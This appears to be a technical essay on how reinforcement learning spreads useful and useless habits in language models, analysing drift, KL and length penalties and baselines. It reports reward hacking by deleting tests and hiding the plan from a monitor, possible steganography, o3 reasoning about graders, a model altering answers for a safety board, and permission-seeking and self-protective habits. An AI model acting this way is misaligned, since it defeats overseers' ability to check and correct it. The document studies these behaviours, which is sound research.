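The best-documented case of a seemingly useless habit is a small experiment on loan applications. *Do Models Say What They Learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write some reasoning and then approve or reject an applicant. The model was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule the prompt didn't mention. It learned the rule within about 150 steps, and on 2,000 new applications it gave the rewarded answer 99.5% of the time.

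The model never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when restating the application. But its reasoning changed in other ways. For one 65-year-old applicant who spent about $1,100 a year more than they earned, the model called the deficit minor when the applicant was Canadian, but called the risk of default relatively high when the applicant was American and otherwise identical.

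In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that reasoning like this is often left over from training. The model learns to get the answer without the text, and nothing then removes the text. Biddulph predicted that the trained model would still follow the rule if it had to answer immediately, and Arditi tested this. Without reasoning, the model gave the rewarded answer 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

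So the model had learned most of the rule well enough to apply it directly. Biddulph attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, since the model had always written reasoning first. That is plausible and fits the better result with the adapted prompt. But the gap of 18 to 26 points could also exist because the written reasoning helped the model answer.

Another of Arditi's tests suggests that it did. The team took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model give a new recommendation after the old reasoning. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, although the rule now required the opposite answer. The share was 75% when the model could add to the old reasoning, and about 37% when it kept only the first half and wrote the rest itself.

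The two results are compatible. The model can get the answer directly from the nationality or from its own wording, which itself depends on the nationality. Without any text, it does fairly well from the nationality alone. When the text points the other way, the answer usually follows the text. The choice to call a deficit minor or a serious risk therefore affects the return and earns real credit. Only the existence of the reasoning section might be vestigial, and even that was useful during training, because one of the three reward functions concerned the required format.

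In the discussion of Arditi's results, one commenter expected the influence of the wording to disappear with longer training, since relying on nationality alone avoids the occasional error. That incentive is weak. At 99.5% accuracy, all the responses in a group of eight would be right 96% of the time, and the answers would then produce no update. This fits Biddulph's idea that habits become fixed when training converges. The habit lasts because the advantages have almost vanished, whether or not it still helps.

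Arditi's team also tried rules based on other attributes, such as income, education and gender. Before each run, they measured the correlation between using the attribute in the reasoning and giving the rewarded answer. Training tended to make the model use the attribute in its reasoning more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

Real credit explains this pattern, but chance drift can't, because its direction is random and nothing measured before training should predict it. Reasoning about income usually leads the model to the right answer when the rule is to approve applicants with positive net income, and to the wrong one when the rule is to approve only those with negative net income. If the model uses income in 40% of responses and this raises its accuracy by 20 percentage points, the expected credit per update is +0.048 times the learning rate,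 or −0.048 times the learning rate if it lowers accuracy by the same amount.

Biddulph concludes that a model may learn patterns that correlate with the right answer but don't cause it. Words that don't affect anything later get no expected credit of their own, but they can still become more common by luck, through shared weights, or because they tend to follow useful words. None of these is needed to explain the income example, because the wording comes before the answer and helps determine it.

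The evidence is limited. Arditi and colleagues call their work preliminary, the changes in wording were modest, and another language model judged whether a response had used the attribute. They also did not calculate the correlation separately for each application, so some of it may come from some applications being easier than others. A stronger test would sample many responses to each application and repeat the training with several seeds.

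Biddulph gives a more speculative example of reasoning that was once useful. In an OpenAI experiment, a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on the result, the model stated this plan briefly. When a monitor penalized such statements, the model wrote at length what looked like attempts to solve the task, then deleted the tests. Biddulph thinks these attempts date from when the model was still trying to solve the problems. They might instead have been rewarded because they made the response look innocent to the monitor. Removing the attempts and running the monitor again would distinguish between these explanations.

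### Strange words in reasoning traces

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote passages full of words like "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage", repeated with no apparent meaning. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), the writer 1a3orn lists six possible causes, several of which could act together:

- The words belong to a new, more efficient language.
- They are by-products that happened to accompany good reasoning, which 1a3orn calls spandrels after the architectural term.
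- They are filler that helps the model to abandon an unproductive line of thought.
- They hide the model's reasoning from people.
- They come from random changes in a language that nothing keeps in place.
- They appear when two learned habits conflict on an unfamiliar problem.

Words that form a new language or serve as useful filler would receive real credit, unlike by-products and random changes, although by-products could still spread through shared weights. 1a3orn suggests removing the words and measuring performance. It should fall a lot if they are a working language, fall somewhat if they are filler, and hardly change if they are by-products.

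If a model stumbles over a word after some good reasoning and then succeeds, the update reinforces both the reasoning and the stumble. This is the argument that such stumbles are learned as by-products. Like Karpathy's complaint about wasted steps, it is true of a single update but not on average, though chance can still make the stumble a habit in one training run.

Some evidence counts against deliberate hiding. 1a3orn cites figures from an earlier study that compared o3's word use with ordinary human writing. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common when o3 solved science questions and 6,943 times as common in tests of its alignment. A model trying to conceal its reasoning should use such words more when it is being tested for misbehaviour, but o3 used this one less. Because the ratios compare o3 with human writing, we can't tell from them when in training the word became common.

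Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied earlier versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Over this stretch, the model reasoned more and more about how its work might be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model explicitly said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't being trained on tests of that kind.

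The model also seldom used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to whoever or whatever was judging it. In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In another, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased substantially during training, but not when a score below the threshold would block deployment instead.

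Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that metagaming has also increased in more recent training runs. We would expect runs to change in the same direction if reasoning about the grader earns reward, but not from chance alone. However, these runs weren't repeats from one starting model, and a later model may have learned from an earlier one's outputs, so they are less independent than runs that differ only in their seed.

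An idea and the word used for it may become common for different reasons. Thinking about the grader could be useful, while "watchers" and "graders" work equally well as names for it. One name could then become more common by chance, as happens with equally correct wordings, and separate runs would develop the same concern under different names. OpenAI's comparison of its own models can't test this if later models inherited their vocabulary from earlier ones.

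Later safety training is another possible cause. According to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, Schoen, who had seen o3's reasoning at several stages, thinks supervised safety training was the most likely reason the reasoning became harder to read. Supervised training can favour particular words on average, as in Liang's model, so the endless repetitions need not be drift in reinforcement learning. But safety training can't have introduced all the odd vocabulary, because the reasoning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote from before that stage already contains "vantage" and "illusions" in places where neither makes much sense.

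The main evidence for a real function came from Jozdien's 2025 paper on illegible reasoning in several models, but part of it did not replicate. The paper gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on difficult science questions an average illegibility score of 4.30. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran that experiment through a different company's servers and got an average of 2.28, with no score above 5. The model also answered 40.5% of questions correctly on the new servers, up from 36.6%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The most likely explanation is that the original server was badly configured, since a defect there could produce both nonsense and mistakes.

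Jozdien accepted that faulty servers had contaminated the results, but still considers some of the paper's other findings interesting, including evidence that models make some use of illegible text. Jozdien also objected that nonsense might be better than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning is best, and only a removal test can settle that. Jozdien had earlier guessed, in the discussion of 1a3orn's typology, that removing strange words would make performance slightly worse.

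Meta's technical report *CWM* (2025) describes how gibberish spread in another model, a coding model trained with groups of eight episodes. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later when some successful episodes containing it were reinforced, especially in long software tasks. Like the argument for by-products, this explanation is incomplete, because failed episodes containing gibberish should have made it less likely. The increase could also have depended on chance, a real benefit on some tasks, or flaws in the estimator, since the trainer accepted episodes whose latest tokens came from a policy up to 100 training steps old.

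CWM's developers discarded any episode that contained a rare token with a probability below about one in 950,000, and gibberish stopped increasing. The filter would have stopped the increase whether chance or real credit caused it, so its success doesn't show which one did.

Strange tokens can also appear because the reward favours them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained to write stories, with their own judgements as the reward, began inserting non-English tokens. One story has a string of symbols in the middle of its opening sentence. The researchers treat this as reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The symbols are useless to a human reader, but a flawed judge can give them real expected credit.

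Reading the traces more closely won't settle these questions. In comments on the metagaming post, Schoen writes that o3's reasoning is so extensive and nonlinear that it fits many mutually exclusive explanations of why the model acted. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models that learned to solve a grid-based game while reasoning incoherently about its rules, but this shows only that the text needn't make sense to us for the model to succeed. The best-supported explanation for o3 is that it had a real incentive to think about graders. Drift, supervised training and a hidden function all remain possible explanations for the individual words.

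### Requests for permissions and other acquisitive habits

The distinction matters more for actions that give an agent extra power or protect it from interference. Suppose an agent begins a task by asking for administrator permissions, saving a password for later, or switching off a time limit. These actions look like steps towards a goal because more access and more time help with almost any task, but they can also come early in a successful attempt without contributing to its success.

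Their expected credit depends on the training tasks. If some repairs require administrator access, asking for it raises the pass rate and earns real credit. If none do, the request has no more effect on the outcome than the backup, and a penalty for unnecessary tool calls would make its credit negative. Similarly, switching off the time limit earns credit only if the limit would have stopped some episodes that went on to succeed.

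Chance drift has no preferred direction, so one run may produce an agent that asks for permission more often and the next an agent that asks less often. If asking helps the agent succeed at its task, its frequency should rise in most runs. With ten runs from the same starting model, chance alone would move at least nine in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

The smaller an action's benefit, the harder it is to distinguish from chance drift. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks and asks for permissions in 1% of episodes, and the trainer uses RLOO with groups of eight. If asking raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points, its accumulated credit exceeds the noise after about 90 updates. If it raises the pass rate by one point, that takes about 36,000 updates, or 3,600 if you average over ten runs. So even when an action helps slightly, chance could still mostly determine whether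 it becomes more or less frequent in any one run.

Even if most runs drift in the same direction, that wouldn't prove that the permissions themselves were useful. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may contribute to self-protective behaviour. Such training may reward models for getting around obstacles, even when this means ignoring some instructions. If the habit carries over to attempts to shut the model down, most runs would become more self-protective even though no training task rewarded self-protection. Removing the obstacles from the training tasks and repeating the runs would test this explanation.

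Schoen and Nitishinskaya provide the closest evidence, but it concerns reasoning about graders more than acquiring anything. In one test that comes closer to acquisition, the model fills in a private survey about possible upgrades and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Changing the answers for the board counts as misbehaviour. During o3's capabilities training, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high and went up and down without a significant net change, even as the model reasoned more about oversight.

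This is weak evidence against a strong push towards that kind of deception in that run. It can't distinguish a weak push from drift, and a rate that starts high has little room to rise. In many of the other alignment tests, misbehaviour increased or stayed similarly high, so the results don't show that changes in misbehaviour generally lacked a direction.

Neither Palisade's suggestion nor OpenAI's results come from repeated runs that started with the same model and tracked acquisitive actions. To test for drift directly, researchers could let agents request permissions in two sets of tasks, one where the permissions never help and one where they sometimes do. They would train at least ten copies of the model on each set and record the logit of the request at regular intervals. If requests rose only in the set where permissions sometimes help, that would suggest they rose because they were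 useful. If requests rose in both sets, something else in training would be increasing them, and researchers could check for a hidden benefit by forcing the request at saved checkpoints.

The two causes also call for different safety checks. If an acquisitive habit grows because it is instrumentally useful, it is likely to recur in other runs, and further training will tend to strengthen it. If it grows by drift, its absence from one run is weak evidence that it will be absent from another run with the same settings, so developers would have to check each trained model separately. They would also have to record the acquisitive habits that became rarer. If an agent has 20 such habits and each is equally likely to rise or fall, about ten will rise in every run, and listing only those ten would wrongly suggest a trend.

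## What limits the drift

Larger batches, smaller steps and better advantage estimates can shrink an irrelevant action's random walk, and penalties can steer the drift in a chosen direction. Each has a drawback, usually more computation or slower learning of useful actions.

### Larger batches and smaller steps

Suppose a trainer has a budget of M episodes, uses n of them per update, and lets them all act on one logit for the backup. It makes M/n updates. With GRPO and mixed results in every group, each update has variance α² · p(1 − p) / n, so the logit's final spread is

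(α / n) · √(M · p(1 − p))

A useful action that earns an average credit of g gains (α / n) · M · g over the same run. Both expressions contain the factor α/n, so doubling the batch has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Either change halves both the drift and the useful learning. The ratio of useful learning to drift improves only with √M, where M is the number of episodes.

The table compares the useless backup with an equally rare action that raises the pass rate one percentage point above the average. It assumes a pass rate of 50% and a known average return as the baseline.

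| Episodes per update | Learning rate | Total episodes | Gain of the useful action's logit | Spread of the backup's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Only the last row has less drift for the same useful gain, and it needs twice as many episodes. Adam changes the amounts but not this conclusion. With Adam, for weights whose gradients are mostly noise, doubling the batch while keeping the total number of episodes fixed divides both the drift and the useful movement by √2.

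Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero during the run doesn't help either. Compared with a constant rate, it halves the useful gain but reduces the spread only to 58%, so the spread is 15% larger for the same gain.

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that raising the group size from 5 to 10 made training take 70% longer. The formula predicts that this change would reduce the spread of an irrelevant action by about 29%, with no loss of useful learning, since the number of updates stays the same. The developers kept groups of 5 as a compromise between performance and computation.

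Some developers use far more episodes per update. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes updates with 1,568 prompts and 16 episodes per prompt, or about 25,000 episodes. If all these episodes shared the backup's logit, the logit's typical change per update would be 56 times smaller than with one group of eight.

### A pull towards the starting model

A KL penalty lowers the training objective by β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference, usually the model at the start of training. Unlike a larger batch, it makes the expected change in an irrelevant action's probability nonzero.

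For a choice between two options, let z be the current logit and z₀ the logit in the reference model. The derivative of the divergence with respect to p is z − z₀, and p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of the logit. The penalty therefore changes the logit at each update by

−α · β · p(1 − p) · (z − z₀)

This pull is zero at the starting probability and grows as the action drifts away. Near the start, it removes a fraction 2αβ · p(1 − p) of the logit's variance at each update, while GRPO's sampling noise adds α² · p(1 − p) / n. The two balance when

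steady spread = √(α / (2βn))

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so rare and common actions settle at the same spread, although rare ones take longer to do so. For the 10% backup, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one group of eight per update, the numbers are:

| β | Steady spread of the logit | Updates to settle | Spread after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, grows without limit | – | 0.34 |
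| 0.001 | 2.5 | about 110,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | about 2,800 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.08 | about 110 | 0.08 |

The formula is only a rough guide for a spread as wide as 2.5. With 100 prompts per update, every spread in the table is ten times smaller, but the settling times stay the same.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) calls β = 0.04 a common value and uses β = 1 as a stress test. At 0.04, the penalty removes only about a sixth of the drift over 1,000 updates.

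The penalty also limits useful actions. If taking an action instead of skipping it raises the average return by d standard deviations, the credit and the pull balance at a logit of z₀ + d/β. At a pass rate of 50%, one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations. An action that raises the pass rate by one point and starts with a probability of 10% would stop at about 15% with β = 0.04 and at 10.2% with β = 1. With β = 0.001, the agent would eventually take it almost every time. A penalty strong enough to stop drift quickly therefore also stops the agent from learning small improvements.

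Without a penalty, an irrelevant action has no such balance point. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states more generally that the optimal policy is degenerate without KL regularization. The KL penalty preserves useless habits that the starting model already had. The UCPO penalty of Lochab and colleagues instead pulls equally correct answers towards equal probabilities.

### Estimating the penalty

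A trainer usually estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and some estimators don't produce the pull derived above. The simplest estimator is the log of the ratio of the current probability to the reference probability. Subtracting it from the reward produces that pull on average. Differentiating it directly adds only noise, a flaw that Mao and colleagues found in their own setup.

Many programs differentiate another estimator, k3. For a sampled action, the gradient is (1 − r) times the score function, where r is the reference probability divided by the current one. If the backup has drifted from 10% down to 0.1%, r is 100. One episode in a thousand then contains a backup, and it raises the backup's logit by about 99β times the learning rate. The average pull is 21 times as strong as the exact one, and nearly all of it comes from these rare episodes.

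*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that such unbounded weights made training unstable, and corrects the estimator so that its gradient is unbiased. Cursor uses the plain log ratio instead of k3, because the variance of k3 becomes extremely large when the two policies are far apart.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the KL penalty on a task of predicting what code does, using RLOO with groups of four and β = 0.1. Training without a penalty did best. Differentiating the log ratio directly, or putting k3 in the reward, tended to hurt performance.

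### How often developers drop the penalty

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, names six projects that trained without the penalty (Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1) and two that kept it (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it "a common practice" and found that training remained stable without it. *KnowRL* (2026) also omits it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because a reference model would not fit in the memory of its two processors.

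Other developers have kept the penalty. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it with a coefficient of 0.001, and *NebulaExp-8B* retains it for stability, although it made little difference to the final score. Cursor and DeepSeek-V3.2 also use it, but DeepSeek's developers weaken or omit it in some domains, such as mathematics. These reports aren't a representative sample, but they show that a developer can't assume the penalty will be present to limit drift.

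*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains why its developers turned the penalty off. They trained one stage with β = 0.001, then continued from the result with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, and according to the survey, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition levelled off. The calculation above predicts almost no pull at this coefficient, probably because it covers one decision with its own logit, whereas in training the penalty acts on every token of a long response and these small pulls can add up through shared weights.

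A KL penalty doesn't limit long-run drift if its reference policy moves along with the policy being trained. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, penalizes KL divergence from the policy that generated the latest episodes, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed in tasks with a single final reward. The penalty keeps each batch of updates small, but it doesn't pull an action's probability back to its initial value.

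### A small cost on the action

If an otherwise useless action has a cost, its expected credit is negative. Suppose taking it lowers the return by c standard deviations compared with skipping it. The average change in its logit is then −c · p(1 − p) learning rates per episode, and the noise in one episode is √(p(1 − p)). Over M episodes the push grows with M and the noise with √M, so they are equal when

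M = 1 / (c² · p(1 − p))

Only episodes that reach the decision contribute to the drift. When the agent passes half the time, a penalty of 0.01 is equivalent to half a percentage point of pass rate.

| Cost, in standard deviations of return | Action at 50% | Action at 10% | Action at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 4 million | 11 million | 100 million |

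An ordinary run can reach the 110,000 episodes in the middle of the table. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 1,024 episodes per step and evaluates its model after 460 steps, or about 470,000 episodes. At that batch size, the push would exceed the noise at around step 110. With the batches in *MiMo-V2.6*, it would do so after five updates. Both figures assume that every episode reaches the decision and that all the prompts share its logit.

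The policy can still use an action after the push against it has overtaken the noise. With a small learning rate, both the push and the noise may have changed the action's probability very little by then. The push also weakens as the action becomes rare, so a penalty removes the last few uses slowly.

### Length penalties

A length penalty slightly reduces the reward for every action that adds text. Without one, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it uses 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes. On average, equal rewards don't discourage long reasoning, but they don't encourage it either, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

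Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a correct answer the reward

1 − λ · σ((length − mean length) / (standard deviation of length))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The mean and standard deviation come from correct answers to the same prompt, and a wrong answer still earns 0. For an answer of average length, adding x standard deviations of length costs about λx/4.

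Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the model passes half the time and λ is 0.1. A useless action that adds 500 tokens then lowers the return by 0.0125 standard deviations. If the model takes that action 10% of the time, the penalty's push exceeds the noise after about 71,000 episodes. If the action adds only 50 tokens, this takes about 7 million episodes. The penalty therefore removes long useless passages much sooner than short habits such as saving a backup.

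Arora and Zanette trained on about 25,600 responses. At these settings, the push would exceed the noise only for actions that add more than about 800 tokens. Yet answers became much shorter overall. With λ = 0.1, a seven-billion-parameter model's answers on the MATH benchmark shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With λ = 0.2, answers to AIME problems shortened from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Accuracy dropped more at λ = 0.4.

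GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a length penalty much stronger than intended. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. If they are spread evenly between 1 − λ and 1, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3, whatever λ is. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they used RLOO's advantages, which skip that step. Cursor omits the division for the same reason.

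GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also increases drift. Without a length penalty, a group in which every episode passes produces no update. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the advantages in such a group have a standard deviation of about 0.03 before the division and 1 after it. An irrelevant action that adds no text, such as the choice of a file name, then gets 35 times as much noise from the group as it would without the division.

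The penalty for an extra token varies. Cursor's penalty flattens as an episode gets longer. Its marginal penalty is proportional to (1 + kx)^(−q), where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q are settings. If q is 0.5 and kx has reached 99, an extra tool call adds a tenth of the penalty it would add at the beginning, and the push needs 100 times as many episodes to overtake the noise. *MiMo-V2.6* deducts nothing from answers within a set tolerance of a reference length, or on prompts that the agent rarely solves. Both choices protect useful work on hard tasks but weaken the push against useless actions there.

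Researchers disagree about whether a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that larger penalties shortened answers faster but also reduced training accuracy faster. Early in training, longer answers were less often correct, so shortening them did little harm to accuracy, but this correlation weakened. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the optimization. With a simple length limit and several changes to the training algorithm, they cut output by over 70% and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. Both results can be right, since a better optimizer can reduce the accuracy lost to shortening without eliminating it.

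### Length penalties and useless reasoning

In the discussion of *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a commenter guessed that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training penalized length strongly, rewarded only the outcome, and used inputs like those in the test. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem but advised against using one, because pressure to use fewer tokens gives a model an incentive to learn steganography (hiding more reasoning in innocent-looking text). The commenter expected only minor steganography.

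The threshold formula suggests that a penalty can remove reasoning with no function, given enough episodes. It is less clear that a small penalty would remove the reasoning in Arditi's loan experiment, where forcing the model to answer immediately lowered its accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, omitting the reasoning would avoid a penalty of at most 0.1, so it would lower the return until the model learned to answer accurately without it. Shortening the reasoning gradually would be easier.

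A length penalty also breaks the tie between equally good wordings, because the shorter one earns slightly more reward. The resulting text can be hard to read even if the model isn't hiding anything. Biddulph mentions a possible case in OpenAI's test-deletion experiment, where the model left out words like "the" and "is" but still wrote long, useless attempts at a solution. Biddulph speculates that some episodes had failed by exceeding a length or time limit, which would have favored dropping the small words.

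Cursor reports that its model sometimes began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and that its engineers add rewards to discourage such behaviours when they appear. Cursor doesn't give a cause, so its report isn't evidence that the length penalty moved the reasoning into the comments. Accuracy and token counts can't settle the objection, because they don't measure whether people can follow the remaining text. Biddulph suggests testing how much a penalty increases steganography, and perhaps paraphrasing each sentence during training to prevent it.

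Biddulph also sees a use for leftover reasoning, as unreliable evidence of what the model used to consider. In the loan task, a length penalty would probably remove all the written reasoning, including this evidence.

### Costs for particular actions

If a program can recognize a useless action, developers can apply a much larger penalty. *MiMo-V2.6* flags malformed tool calls and similar errors, sets the advantage of the flagged tokens to zero in passing episodes, and multiplies their negative advantage by a factor above 1 in failing ones. If half the episodes pass, this is equivalent to a penalty of more than half a standard deviation, which is enough to exceed the noise within a few dozen episodes. But the developer has to know in advance which actions to flag.

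For other useless work, *MiMo-V2.6* uses a second model that compares the passing solutions in a group, partly on whether they make unnecessary changes, and shifts credit towards the better ones. In a comparison on coding tasks, turns and tokens grew rapidly without this grader, but the number of turns stayed roughly stable with it. The grader's advantage still applies to the whole episode, so actions that don't affect its judgement continue to drift.

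### What a perfect critic would do

A critic can remove the noise at its source. Let V(h) be the exact average return from history h, and V(h, a) the exact average just after the agent takes option a. A one-step advantage uses the difference between these predictions instead of the final score:

A = V(h, a) − V(h)

If a decision doesn't affect the outcome, every option has the same average return q, and so does the history before it. The advantage, which is the option's average return minus the history's, is then q − q = 0 in every sample, whether the episode later passes or fails. The action therefore gets no credit, either on average or from sampling noise, though updates to other decisions can still change its probability through shared weights.

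The critic has to make its second prediction before the environment responds. Suppose copying the folder sometimes takes unusually long, a sign that the machine is slow and the tests may time out. A prediction made after this delay would be lower, and the backup would get some of the blame. Such changes average out to zero, but they bring back part of the noise.

A real critic also makes errors. If it overrates the position after a backup by e₁ and the position after skipping one by e₀, the backup's logit changes on average by

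α · p(1 − p) · (e₁ − e₀)

An error of one percentage point in the difference therefore has the same effect as a real benefit of one point. A critic that continues to learn may correct the error, but until then the error pushes the action's probability in one direction.

The errors can be large when the critic misjudges the task. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, episodes with a backup passed 25 percentage points more often, although the backup made no difference. A critic that couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones would learn this gap. On easy tasks, where the agent saves a backup 30% of the time, the logit for saving one would then rise by 0.0525 times the learning rate per update, about twice the credit for reading the error log. A group baseline avoids this error because it compares episodes from the same prompt. The PPO and GRPO runs of Wei and colleagues show the same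 trade-off between noise and bias.

Instead of learning a critic, a trainer could run many fresh continuations from the point just after each option. Estimating a pass rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 continuations per option, so this is practical only for a few selected decisions.

### The optimal token baseline

*The Optimal Token Baseline* tries to reduce noise without a critic. It gives each token position t its own baseline, a weighted average of the returns in the group:

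Bₜ = Σ (Gₜ · Wₜ) / Σ Wₜ

The sums run over the episodes. Gₜ is the reward still to come, which with a single final score is just that score. Wₜ adds up the squared lengths of the score functions for all tokens so far. The method estimates each squared length from the model's output probabilities, as

1 − 2 · (probability of the chosen token) + (sum of all squared token probabilities)

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of saving a backup copy. If this is treated as a choice between two tokens, the weight is 1.62 when the agent saves a copy and 0.02 when it doesn't. An episode with many unlikely choices therefore has more influence on the baseline. Calculating the weights requires no extra pass through the network.

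Both models trained on mathematics problems with groups of 16, 128 prompts per update and no KL penalty. One answered directly, and the other could run Python code over up to five turns. The table gives each method's best average score during training, in percent. SimpleTIR is an existing method that discards invalid episodes.

| Setting and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
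| Direct, GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Direct, RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| Direct, token baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
| With code, GRPO | 18.5 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| With code, SimpleTIR | 26.7 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| With code, token baseline | 28.1 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 84.7 |

Much of the token baseline's gain comes from avoiding collapse. In the runs with code, every other method collapsed within about 100 steps except SimpleTIR, which collapsed later. The token baseline remained stable, including with a 14-billion-parameter model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens and with up to ten turns. This is good evidence that the baseline makes training more stable, but the scores don't measure how the probabilities of irrelevant actions changed.

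For an irrelevant action with its own logit, the method's baseline Bₜ can't reduce noise more than the average return does in a large group. If episodes with unlikely choices pass more often, the weighting raises Bₜ above that average and makes the updates to the irrelevant action's logit slightly noisier. The weighting is meant to reduce noise in the gradient as a whole, even if this adds noise to some parts of it.

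In small groups, the weights also shrink the updates for rare actions, much as a smaller learning rate would. If the backup is the first action, an episode that contains one has 81 times the weight of an episode without one, so the baseline is close to that episode's own return. In a group of eight, this reduces the noise to 66% of its level with the plain group mean, but it also reduces the credit for an equally rare useful action to 62%. The effect fades later in an episode, because one choice hardly changes the accumulated weight. This effect may also explain why a variant that used only the current token's weight did worse, although the paper attributes the difference to correlations between tokens.

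With the token baseline, groups of 4 matched the performance of groups of 32 while using 66% fewer tokens in direct answering and 68% fewer with code. A group of 4 uses an eighth of the episodes, so if responses were equally long, the direct-answering runs with groups of 4 needed about 2.7 times as many updates. With a fixed learning rate and equally large advantages, 2.7 times as many updates, each with eight times the variance, would give an irrelevant action about 22 times as much accumulated variance. The experiments used a version of Adam, which would reduce the ratio to about 2.7 for weights that receive only noise. Stable training with small groups therefore saves computation but can leave irrelevant actions with more drift.
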